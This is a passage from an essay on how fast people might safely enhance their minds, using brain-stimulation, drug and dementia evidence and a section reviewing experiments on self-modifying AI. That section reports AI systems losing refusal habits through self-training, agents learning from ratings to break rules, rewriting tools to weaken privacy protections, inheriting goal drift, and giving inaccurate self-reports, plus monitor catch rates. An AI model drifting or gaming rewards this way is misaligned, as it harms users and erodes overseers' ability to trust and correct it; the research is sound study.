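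*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a Dutch case report by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man who had received electrodes three years earlier. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and got badly into debt. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the current, he regained his judgement but could no longer leave his bed.

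No stimulator setting gave the patient both a clear mind and reasonable movement. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that the margin between the two states had shrunk as his disease advanced. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward, able to move but manic. When the stimulation was off, his doctors considered him competent to decide, and he chose the ward. They had him legally committed, as he wished.

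The device let him judge the manic state while he wasn't manic. In her month-long trials, Ruth instead decides whether to keep each change while she still has it. A protective AI could undo the change at the end of the month and then ask whether she wants it back. If the change had made her indifferent to her children, she would love them again by the time she answered.

This would work best with small steps. If Ruth went back from 4.4 items to four, she could probably still follow most of what she had thought during the month. If she went back from forty, she might remember having had excellent reasons for keeping the change but be unable to understand them.

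We know less about what the Dutch patient thought of his manic self. He may have tolerated the mania so that he could move. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt more authentic when stimulated, while Walter Glannon saw his choice as an autonomous decision that would take away his autonomy. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) objects that Kraemer's reading is speculative without the patient's own account.

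Once he was manic again, he could not competently change his mind. His doctors could have switched the device off from time to time to ask him again, but he would have been unable to leave his bed each time.

Richter thinks written instructions could help patients who fall into untreatable mania. But he thinks that if an implant had changed only someone's personality, removing the implant would intrude too far on her autonomy, even if she had asked for this beforehand. Value drift in a competent person would look much like such a change. So on Richter's view, Ruth's instructions to her later selves could protect her if she went mad, but not if her values drifted.

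### When switching off is not enough

Manic patients sometimes refuse to let doctors adjust the stimulator because they don't realise anything is wrong. Schermer's *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation* (2011) argues that doctors may intervene without consent if an incompetent patient is doing severe harm. The patient can decide what to do next once he is competent again. Schermer adds that dilemmas as stark as the Dutch one seem to be rare.

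This procedure assumes that the old state comes back. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after his operation, attacked hospital staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the current, which suggests that the stimulation was causing it. Doctors controlled his symptoms with an antipsychotic drug.

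But *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on a patient with no history of bipolar disorder who stayed manic long after the stimulation stopped. Switching off a device does not guarantee that the brain will return to how it was. If Ruth were relying on being able to reverse her changes, it would be sensible to test this on an early, harmless change, before she badly needed to undo one.

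### When the treatment works

After a successful operation, some patients can move again, but their emotional well-being and relationships get worse. Schermer reports that many have difficulty adjusting in their marriages, their work and their view of themselves. When a husband no longer needs his wife's help to dress, the change is good, but it upsets an arrangement they had both got used to. Some patients in one study said they felt like a robot or "an electric doll".

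Schermer suggests that rapid changes can interrupt a person's life story, and that picking it up again may take time and effort. This is some of the most direct medical evidence for leaving time between enhancements, but it is not conclusive. Some patients may have been disappointed because they expected too much of the operation, and a slower recovery might have disappointed them too.

Leentjens and his co-authors ask whether the patient finds a changed sense of self disruptive or liberating. They don't regard the change as a problem in itself, since divorce and widowhood also force people to revise who they think they are. Someone whose obsessions have ruled her life for twenty years may be glad to become a different sort of person within a week.

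### How strong the evidence is

Dramatic cases attract philosophers. Richter, for example, was still discussing the Dutch patient 22 years after the original report. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, reviewed more than 1,535 articles on whether stimulation changes personality, identity and related features of the self. They found that theoretical papers had multiplied while first-hand studies of patients remained scarce, and that much of the evidence came from single cases. They still considered such changes a serious ethical concern.

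Group studies are more reassuring. In *Neuropsychological and psychiatric changes after deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2008), Witt, Daniels and colleagues randomly assigned 123 patients to stimulation or the best available drug treatment. Over six months, ten of the 60 patients in the stimulation group had severe psychiatric problems, compared with eight of the 63 in the drug group. Stimulation reduced anxiety and slightly impaired verbal fluency.

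A trial of that size can easily miss a rare effect. If stimulation transformed the values of one patient in a hundred, there would be a 55% chance that none of the 60 would be affected. The trial also did not track whether patients still cared about the same people and causes, so it can't rule out subtler changes.

In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, a reply to the review, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) agree that ethical claims should match the evidence, but they want to temper concerns about personality change without dismissing them. They point out that these changes are hard to study and that some trial designs work better than others for this purpose.

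Another reply, *Pragmatism and the importance of interdisciplinary teams in investigating personality changes*, supports the review and raises the concern that philosophers are causing unjustified fear. In *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, by contrast, the neurosurgeon Cyron (2016) thinks his profession plays down mental side effects, including possible effects on moral competence.

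Recent publications haven't settled the matter. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025), a review of the psychological effects, says that stimulation may affect personality and identity but calls for stronger evidence and more cautious conclusions. In a conceptual article, Richter calls for new studies that include patients' own perspectives. For now, the case reports show that stimulation can alter a person drastically, but they give little idea of how often it changes values.

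### Drugs that change what people want

The evidence on dopamine drugs is much better because millions of people take them. Dopamine agonists mimic dopamine in the brain. They make movement easier, but they also act on circuits that make rewards attractive, and some patients start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues published a study of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* reports that they selected patients at random from scheduled clinic visits and interviewed them. The medical news site MDedge reported that 17% of those taking a dopamine agonist had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with 7% of the others. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they produced about ten extra cases for every hundred people who took them.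 Most people could therefore take the drug without this effect, and an enhancement that was safe for most people might still change Ruth.

Doctors don't prescribe dopamine agonists at random, and younger patients are more likely to get them and more prone to impulse control disorders. But other findings also suggest that the drugs contribute. In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found these disorders in 15.4% of patients taking agonists and 6.9% of those not taking them. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found them in 12.7% of patients with Parkinson's and 1.6% of people without it, and the risk rose with the dose of agonist.

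Some studies give much higher figures. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found at least one compulsive behaviour in about 45% of patients. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* (2026) found symptoms in 42 of 90 Brazilian patients. Both relied on questionnaires, which pick up milder behaviour than a diagnostic interview does. The European figure includes spending too much time on hobbies.

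Jean-Christophe Corvol and his colleagues followed 411 patients, and about 45% developed an impulse control disorder within five years, according to The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*. If the risk was the same every month, only about 1% would have developed one in the first month. In a group of a hundred patients, a trial like Ruth's would therefore catch about one of the 45 cases.

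A compulsion can develop without a change in values. A man who gambles in secret and hates himself for it has kept his values but lost some control over his behaviour. Another man's values may change, so that he thinks poker is a good way to spend his pension. The surveys count both as gamblers, so they can't show how often the drugs change what people care about.

### Why patients may not notice

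A neurologist told MDedge that patients deny or minimise these behaviours. Some may be ashamed, but others may sincerely see nothing wrong. A new desire feels much like an old one, and a man who takes pills for a tremor has no obvious reason to connect them with his growing interest in poker. He also has to judge whether he gambles too much while the drug is making gambling more attractive to him.

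People with mania often don't realise they are ill. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, researchers who work on self-adjusting brain stimulators discussed patients who don't recognise that their mental state is harming them. A wife who opens the bank statements may notice the harm before the patient does.

Patients often recover when doctors change the treatment, though they don't get back any savings they lost. *Progress of non-motor symptoms in early-onset Parkinson's disease* says that lowering the dose of dopamine drugs usually helps control compulsive behaviour. Corvol's patients also improved, though gradually, after they stopped taking agonists. Some people become anxious or depressed when they stop, and their movement may get worse.

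Recovery suggests that the drugs often override old preferences without erasing them. It is doubtful whether Ruth's old preferences would still be there after 24 years.

### Slow change in dementia

Dementia usually changes a person over years, so it can help test whether gradual change preserves identity. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives, mostly spouses, of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral character first, making people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly takes away movement and usually leaves character alone.

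| Average rating by relatives | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Depth of the changes (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Effect on daily functioning (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so severity doesn't explain why frontotemporal dementia had the largest effect on identity. Even so, when relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia rated whether the patient was still "the same person underneath", their average was almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so many evidently still recognised the person they had known.

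Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the separate effect of each symptom. One standard deviation more moral change went with a difference of 0.73 in perceived identity change. Language problems had a much smaller effect, at 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect. This fits what healthy people say about imaginary patients. Relationships also suffered most where moral traits had changed, and the feeling that the patient had become someone else statistically accounted for that link.

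Relatives had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier on average. After symptoms were controlled for, the length of the illness made no measurable difference to perceived identity. If two patients have changed by the same amount, the one who has been ill longer has changed more slowly. This makes the comparison a rough test of pace, and slower change did not seem to preserve perceived identity any better.

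The test has several weaknesses. None of these diseases changes people overnight, and a long illness can include a few sudden declines. The participants were volunteers from online support groups. The same person rated both the patient's morals and his identity, so a wife who felt estranged might have given her husband low ratings on both.

The patients also lacked the value continuity that Ruth might have during a slow enhancement, because people with frontotemporal dementia often don't know they are ill. They may have eight years to notice what is happening to them, but the disease damages the judgement they would need to do so.

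## Experiments on AI systems that retrain or rewrite themselves

Researchers can save a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, let one copy alter itself for a hundred rounds, and then give the altered and saved copies the same test. They can't do this with a man who has dementia, because there is no copy of him that stayed well. The test results are also relevant to the protective AI, which would have to keep its own values while it improved.

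Most of these experiments measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, or how often an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) breaks a rule about privacy or permission. Refusing such requests and following such rules are habits that developers train into a model. These habits are narrower than values, and a model could lose them without acquiring any new aim.

Models can alter themselves in three main ways. A model can train on its own output, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. It can keep notes on past tasks and read them before new ones, without changing its weights. Or it can rewrite the instructions, tools and code it runs with.

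### Training on one's own output

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) tested two models, Phi-4 and Qwen3, on 20 harmful requests that both initially refused or answered safely. Each model answered a request after seeing an extra remark, such as the word "Excellent". They then trained it to give the same answer without the remark. They repeated this with the newly trained model for each remaining request.

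The first answers were all safe, and the remark did not make the original models any more willing to help with harm. But compliance rose gradually as training continued. After four passes through the 20 requests, or 80 small adjustments, Phi-4 complied with 94% of the harmful requests in a separate test, up from 26%. Qwen3 went from 31% to 97% in six passes. The researchers took these figures from the pass with the highest compliance in each run, leaving out models that had started to produce gibberish.

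The models' scores in mathematics and in following instructions held up, so a test of ability would not have detected the change. Larger models drifted further than smaller ones.

This probably happened because the teacher, which was the same model with the remark added, kept changing. In a simplified picture, the remark puts the teacher one unit ahead of the student. The student can drift by at most one unit if the teacher is fixed, but by another unit every round if the teacher is always the latest student plus the remark. Compliance with harmful requests did not rise when Abdel Sadek and colleagues froze the teacher as the original model, or when they trained the models on the original safe answers instead.

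Gandhi has the same problem with his pills, and the frozen teacher is like the friend who takes none.

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of taking smaller steps. In one variant, Qwen3 learned in steps less than a third as large, and after 20 passes it complied with 73% of harmful requests. That variant also used a different remark and training rule, so it can't establish whether the smaller steps helped. But it shows that small steps are not enough if the standard changes along with the model being trained.

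Training a model to be more capable can also make it less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had models invent coding problems and learn from solving them. The share of safe responses, measured every ten steps, drifted downwards over 200 training steps. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before the coding training.

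A trait can also fade over generations of models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked a planted trait through several lines of models and found that about 90% of its strength survived each generation. At that rate, half of its strength is gone after six or seven generations. Ruth, losing 3% of her commitments a year, would take about 23 years to lose half, but a line of models that produced a new generation every day would take about a week. The estimate rests on only twenty test prompts, and nobody was trying to preserve the trait.

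Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the values that models expressed while developers were teaching them how to behave. They found that different training methods produced different values even when the data was the same.

### Learning from memory

Shao and colleagues also had a coding agent do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and let it write notes on strategies for later use. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. When it could see its notes, it refused only 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

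In another of their experiments, the change was sudden. A simulated customer-service agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds and remembered how they rated it. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request some time after round 50 and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings and began to act on that conclusion. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check, so exactly how the collapse unfolded is uncertain. But a slower average pace of change would not have prevented it, because a single event caused most of it.

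*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) also found that safe behaviour eroded quickly once agents learned that breaking the rules paid off.

An agent can also inherit goal drift from another agent's history. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models as managers of a fictional hedge fund, with the goal of maximising its profits. The models kept to this goal well under pressure. But when they took over from an agent that had already drifted from it, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it, even though they were more capable than that agent.

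Drift caused by memories should be fairly easy to undo. When Shao and colleagues tested seven leading models with records of past cases, many of their responses were unsafe, but none were unsafe without the records. Deleting such records doesn't change a model's weights. Ruth has no such separation between what she remembers and how she thinks.

### Rewriting tools and instructions

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that worked with the emails, calendar and health records of a fictional user. Some copies could revise their instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback, and others could not change. Both groups were given the same 720 later tasks. The copies that had changed completed 47.2% of them, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. They also failed 316 safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none.

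That zero is partly due to the method, because the researchers searched for cases in which the changed copy failed and the unchanged one did not. Across every version of the tasks they tried, the changed copies failed 32% of the time and the unchanged ones 24%. This is a fairer estimate of the difference, though it still comes from a search for failures.

Rewriting tools was the most dangerous change, with failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. A fault like that can cause harm whenever the agent uses the tool, even if the agent's reasoning at the time is sensible. A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught 71% of harmful outputs overall (56 of 79), but only 55% of those involving tools.

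A study of models' stated values is more reassuring. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 an empty set of standing instructions and let them rewrite it, test the result, and choose when to stop. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in all six models' instructions. They persisted even in a 101-round run by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in which roughly 30% of the distinct words were new each round.

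The weights never changed in this experiment, so the same model wrote every version and could put back anything the previous version had left out. Ruth's enhancement would also change the writer. The versions are also only statements, and a model can write that it values honesty without being honest.

Stated values seem to hold up less well when agents are trying to improve a score. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short value statements based on Schwartz's theory, such as one favouring bold changes and another favouring caution. When the agents could revise their statements in each of 15 rounds, the performance gap between agents with different values shrank to about a third of its size. Most of the statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow several times longer. Similar performance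 doesn't prove that the agents' values had become similar. But a statement that starts as a general preference for boldness and becomes advice about one programming puzzle no longer expresses much of a value.

### Checks and their limits

Regular checks can help a great deal if they are updated as conditions change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite small permission-checking programs to make them cheaper to run. Some versions saved money by storing the fact that a user had permission instead of checking again, and they passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission, which made the shortcut unsafe even though the program had not changed.

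In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program because it relied on old test scores, even though it had a correct program in storage each time. When it retested the programs under the new rule, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the original tests, though three of these programs were still unsafe on a separate set of tests.

Some systems kept running a program after tests showed it had failed, because all the proposed replacements had failed too. It was safer to return to an earlier version that passed the current tests, or to stop until there was one. With full testing or this kind of rollback, the main experiment ended with correct programs that still cut running costs by over 43%, not counting the tests. Starting repairs from the original program usually worked better than patching the broken one.

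*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) describes a kind of loss that testing each change can miss. An agent may have several safety rules that prevent the same harm. It can delete one, then another, with no visible effect, because the remaining rules still prevent the harm. The harm appears only later, for example when a weaker model takes over the same instructions and can't rely on the one rule that is left. Stopping the agent from editing its safety rules worked better than testing for harm alone, as did accepting a change only if the agent would stay safe after losing any one of the remaining rules.

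People have overlapping safeguards too. Ruth might be patient with her mother out of love, habit and a promise to her brother. If an enhancement removed the love, her family might not notice until the habit failed too.

Safeguards can also block improvements. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), they halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The tests agreed with later performance only about 56% of the time, so the safeguards made the system more cautious but no better at telling good updates from harmful ones. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that a system may also use changes it has already approved to revise its standards, which can reinforce its blind spots.

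### Asking the model

Models can sometimes report that they have changed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful through narrow training described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after corrective training. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that a model's self-description can fail to match its behaviour, depending on its training data. A model's report that it has become worse is a good reason to investigate, but a report that nothing is wrong is weaker evidence.

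Models can also report changes that did not happen. During the long run Stroganov describes, GPT-4o announced a "remarkable evolution" after mostly swapping some adjectives and headings. He later showed GPT-4o pairs of answers, one written under the old instructions and one under the new, without telling it which was which. In 20 comparisons, it showed no reliable preference for either version. GPT-5.1, a later model, did notice a difference, but it chose the older version eight times and the newer one three.

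This kind of blind test would be easy to adapt for people. Ruth's friends could read letters she wrote before and after each step, with the dates removed, and say in which ones she seems kinder.

### What carries over to people

The rates of drift almost certainly don't carry over to Ruth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that most of the change in their models affected the first few words of an answer, which suggests that refusal was a rather shallow habit. Ruth's honesty is presumably deeper, and nobody would train her on 20 repeated requests and the word "Excellent". Researchers can also restore a model exactly and run it beside an unaltered copy, whereas Ruth has no copy and making one would create another person.

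These experiments are also measured in rounds rather than years. A saved model does not think between rounds, so leaving it alone for a year would change nothing. Ruth, by contrast, would spend a year between steps living with her family and getting used to her new mind. The experiments can therefore show what happens when somebody checks a mind between changes, but not whether time to reflect would help.

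The ways drift escaped notice seem more likely to carry over to Ruth's case, because they depend on how people or machines judge a series of changes. A committee overseeing her could also trust old test results or compare her only with how she was a year earlier.

### Whether a protective AI would keep its values

In theory, an agent that judges changes by its present goal and foresees their effects will protect that goal. Current models don't foresee all the effects, since a friendly remark can undo their safety training. A superintelligence would understand itself far better, but it might also make much more complicated changes.

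It would have some advantages over Ruth. It could try each improvement on a copy, keep earlier versions of itself, and go back to one if something went wrong. It could also give its original version a permanent say, like the frozen teacher. But the original might not be able to follow what a much more capable successor was doing. If each version judged only the next one, it would be easier to find judges that could keep up, but the standard could shift again. The original might still be able to check simple things, such as whether its successor asks Ruth before altering her brain.

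There is little evidence yet that a system can preserve a safety property over many cycles of self-modification without human control over its goals, feedback or updates. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety eroded along every route of self-modification it examined, but the question remains open.

A protective AI could reduce the risk by improving itself only when its task required it. This would be easier if it were already capable enough to keep people safe, and harder if it had to stay ahead of people who were becoming superintelligent. In the harder case, it would be changing alongside Ruth, as the Russian's wife changed alongside her husband, and might not notice that both it and Ruth had drifted.

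## How a protective AI could set the pace, and the objections

Suppose the protective AI has kept its values, and Ruth asks it tonight for a working memory of forty items. Yudkowsky thought when he was young that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked. By the time he wrote *Devil's Offers* (2008), he had decided he had believed this only because it was easy to sell to other people.

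### A world that grants every request

His example is John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which superintelligent machines called Sophotechs serve a very free society. The law forbids no peaceful activity, so adults may have their minds rewritten on request. When Phaethon comes of age, his father warns him that he may be tempted to cut out his human weaknesses by abrupt mental surgery or to indulge them, and that society will help him do either. A man can delete his own judgement in one rash moment, and afterwards nobody may cure him against his will.

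This society does test people first. Most of Phaethon's relatives can't take the tests until they are eighty, and most fail at least twice. But those who pass keep their powers for the rest of their very long lives. If a careful person has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing something rash that he can't undo, his chance of avoiding it for 10,000 years is only 37%. To raise that to 90%, he would need a yearly risk below about 1 in 95,000. Yudkowsky doubts that even a hundred-year-old human could be so reliable, and adds that people may not want to have to be that strong at every moment.

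Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways an AI could handle a dangerous power. If Ruth spends thirty years learning neuroscience and builds a device to alter her own brain, the AI could forbid her to use it. If her neighbour builds one, the AI could let him sell it to her. Or the AI could offer her one itself. He objects mainly to the third, which gives people a power long before they would have reached it themselves. He puts sales somewhere in between, and thinks protecting people from powers they have grown into is a separate and more awkward problem.

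### Building it yourself

Yudkowsky suggests that people might modify their own minds only with tools they have learned to build, so that the difficulty acts as a "natural limiter". Someone who wanted to stimulate her brain's pleasure centres would have to locate them and make her own surgical tools. For the most dangerous changes she would also have to do the science herself, and the AI might even ban standard textbooks in some fields. He hopes that by the time people are clever enough to do themselves serious harm, they will be clever enough to avoid it. He admits that he is drifting into science fiction plots.

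The limiter would slow people down most at the start. Suppose Ruth's first 10% step takes ten years of study, and each step makes her clever enough to manage the next in 20% less time. The second step takes eight years and the third takes 6.4. All 24 take about fifty years, but the last, which is the largest in absolute terms, takes only three weeks. That is alarming unless her wisdom has grown along with her skill.

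There is no strong reason to expect that it will have. The limiter selects for ability in neuroscience, so a brilliant neuroscientist in despair would get past it before a sensible bus driver did. It also works only if the first person to succeed can't teach everyone else, which is why Yudkowsky has to consider banning textbooks. Surgeons don't normally operate on their own heads, for good reasons, and Ruth too would be safer with help, as long as it didn't also take away her time to think.

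### Help that does too much

An offer can do harm even if Ruth turns it down. In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a computer game with a corridor that runs past all the enemies to the goal and supplies everything the player would have earned on the hard route. A player who never enters the corridor still sees it and enjoys the game less. One reader has this experience with *Skyrim*, which lets players lower the difficulty at any time, so every hard battle tempts the reader to make the next one easier. Ruth might feel the same if she spent a year learning to follow forty-part arguments on paper, knowing that the AI could have saved her the work in a night.

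Some of the essay's other evidence now looks weaker, though the corridor example doesn't depend on it. The essay cites research in which having more options made people less satisfied, but a reader later pointed to work that found no significant effect. It also mentions an experiment in which people who resisted a cookie did worse on later mental tests, but large replications have mostly failed to find such effects.

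Help can also make a person's own efforts irrelevant. *Free to Optimize* describes an AI that wants a man to have at least a million dollars. The AI predicts that he will earn $999,750 and gives him $250. He seems to have done nearly everything himself, but the AI would have given him the whole million if it had predicted that he would do nothing. An AI that gave him a million at the start and then left would have helped him far more and controlled him less, because every dollar he earned afterwards would have made him a dollar richer.

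A protective AI could control Ruth in the same way by choosing her schedule. If it wanted her to love her children at sixty-four, it could predict the outcome of every possible schedule and pick one with that result. She would make 24 decisions, but the AI would have settled the outcome before the first. Yudkowsky prefers a world with improved rules that are stable and simple enough for people to plan around, as they plan around gravity. He compares this to courts following precedent, which keeps the law predictable even when a fresh decision might be slightly better.

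However, one rule for everybody will suit some people badly. Dopamine drugs make some patients gamble, though most don't have this reaction, and a pace that is safe for Ruth might likewise be dangerous for her sister. The AI could publish one method that sets different paces for different people, such as having each person wait until their brain has been stable for six months. Drivers already follow a rule that varies with conditions when speed limits are lower in the rain.

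### Six rules

A protective AI could limit the pace of enhancement with several kinds of rule, alone or together.

| Rule | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes no unrequested offers | Temptation and pressure from the AI | Everyone soon knows what it can do, and friends make offers too |
| Applicants must pass a test of maturity | Requests from people who can't yet judge them | The test makes mistakes, and examines only the mind before the change |
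| No step may exceed a maximum size | Damage from large jumps, and changes too big to understand | A person can take many small steps in one day |
| People wait before the first step and between steps | Rash requests, and problems that appear slowly | A bad desire can last longer than the wait |
| Each step begins as a trial, and the AI can restore the earlier state | Mistakes that the person can notice | She may no longer want to go back, or the brain may not fully recover |
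| She makes commitments before she starts | Slides like Gandhi's, in which every step looks reasonable | They can protect bad values as well as good ones |

Ruth's request satisfies the first rule because she asked. But the AI should be careful about what counts as asking. If she says, "What is the best thing you could do for me?", an honest answer may amount to an offer of enhancement. The AI might also find the offer she is least able to resist just by searching for what she would like most. A cautious version of the rule would let the AI answer factual questions about enhancement but never raise the subject.

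Next Ruth takes the test. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 applicants aren't ready, and the test fails 80% of them but also fails 10% of those who are ready. It then turns away 40 unready people and 95 ready ones, so 70% of those who fail should have passed. Ten unready people get through. Retakes give ready applicants another chance, but they also let more unready people through. An unready person with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 49% chance of passing within three attempts and an 89% chance within ten. So even if Ruth passes, the other rules should still apply to her.

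Each step can be at most 10%, so she can't have forty items tonight. But with that limit alone, she could have them by tomorrow night by taking a step every hour. So the AI also makes her wait a year between steps, and a year before the first one in case she is asking because of a humiliating week at work. After every sixth step the wait is five years, because some problems take longer than a year to appear. She takes her first step at forty-one and her last at seventy-six.

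Eleven months after each step, the AI returns her to her previous state for a month, and she decides while in that state whether to keep the change. The Dutch Parkinson's patient chose in much the same way, with his stimulator switched off. Not everyone will like this rule. In *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, the neuroscientist and transhumanist Anders Sandberg notes that tattoos and similar alterations matter to people partly because they are permanent. Some people might feel the same about a new mind, as others do about marriage. But they could still make the change permanent after a few trials, and it is hard to see what they would lose by starting with a reversible one.

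Finally, Ruth writes down some commitments, such as never being cruel to her children and not abandoning her mother. The AI enforces them, like the friend who takes none of Gandhi's pills. Ruth may later have good reasons to change a commitment, so the AI lets her do so if she waits five years and still wants the change after it has put her back several steps. These conditions make it hard for her to drop a commitment on a whim but still let her correct a mistake.

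Even with all six rules in place, the AI could miss slow drift in something Ruth didn't think to write down, such as her sense of humour. It could reduce this risk by keeping a detailed record of her at forty and comparing each later version of her with it. The thirty-six years of appointments would also be a burden on her.

### Making the AI wait for people

In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014), the philosopher Franco Cortese argues that an AI should improve itself only as fast as people can improve alongside it. Before each upgrade, it would have to raise people to the level it was about to reach, and use a test of equal intelligence to check that it had succeeded. Nobody would be superintelligent compared with anyone else, only with their past selves.

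Cortese thinks it is unethical for any single agent, even a friendly one, to decide humanity's fate. His plan also makes the AI easier to supervise, because the people checking it are as clever as it is. He recognises that people can't be hurried much, because brains reorganise themselves gradually. He thinks changing too many connections at once could break the continuity between a person's past and future experience. Software has no such limit, so people would set the pace for both themselves and the AI.

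If Ruth's 10% a year is typical, the AI could double its ability only about every seven years. That pace is fine if it is the only advanced AI, but another AI that ignored the rule would soon overtake it. The plan also gives the AI a reason to rush people. It can't upgrade itself again until their intelligence has been raised, so it may favour bigger steps or an easier test. And some people will refuse enhancement. Either the AI waits for them forever, or everyone else has a reason to pressure them, or the AI leaves them behind and gives up on equality.

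A milder version might keep the useful part. The AI could be far more capable than people from the start, as a protective AI probably has to be, but delay each optional upgrade until people understand the previous one.

### The right to alter oneself

Many people will feel that Ruth's mind is hers to change. Sandberg defends this view in *Morphological Freedom* (2013). He argues that people have a right to life and to seek happiness, which requires freedom, and that they can't be free if others control their bodies. He concludes that they have a right to modify their bodies, including their brains, because freedom of thought requires freedom of brain activity.

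Sandberg presents this as a negative right. Nobody may stop Ruth from changing herself or force her to change, but nobody has to help her. Sandberg says that if he wants green skin, that is his own problem. A protective AI could therefore decline to operate on Ruth without violating her right, but it could not confiscate a device she had built. This fits well with Yudkowsky's distinction between withholding a gift and forbidding a power, although the two men view paternalism differently.

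The reply is weaker if only the AI can do the operation. A baker may refuse to sell someone bread, but a baker who owned all the bread in the world would in effect be the government. Critics of Sandberg made a related point about people. Gregor Wolbring argued that a right merely to be left alone favours those who are already most able, and Dale Carrico argued that real consent requires things like trustworthy information and healthcare. On their view, the AI might owe Ruth its help. But it could still help her gradually, just as a state can recognise a right to marry and require a couple to wait a few weeks.

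The right is also least clear for changes to what a person wants, where pace matters most. In his talk, Sandberg considers informed, consenting adults and sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a hard case. He says in his later chapter that if the right rests on autonomy, it can't cover changes that undermine autonomy. Ruth might therefore have a strong claim to a better memory and a weaker one to a drug that would make her agree with everybody, though a better memory may also change what she wants.

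Sandberg gives a practical reason for allowing some people to go faster. Somebody has to try a new kind of mind before anyone can learn what it is like, so people who experiment on themselves can benefit everyone, and may have a duty to publish what happens. Suppose 200 well-informed volunteers take each step five years before anyone else. If the step causes a serious problem in one person in fifty within three years, there is a 98% chance that at least one volunteer will have it before Ruth's turn comes. Letting volunteers go first seems better than stopping everyone or letting everyone go at once, though it is hard on the volunteers.

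### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of these deaths. He compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal disease. If people now have an average of 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if ageing were cured, then launching a superintelligence raises their life expectancy unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. In many of his models, the best delay is a few years at most.

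Bostrom is discussing when to launch an AI, and he considers only the interests of people already alive. His argument does not apply directly to enhancement, because a protective AI could cure Ruth's ageing at once and still enhance her mind slowly. But his method is useful for working out what she would lose under the slow plan.

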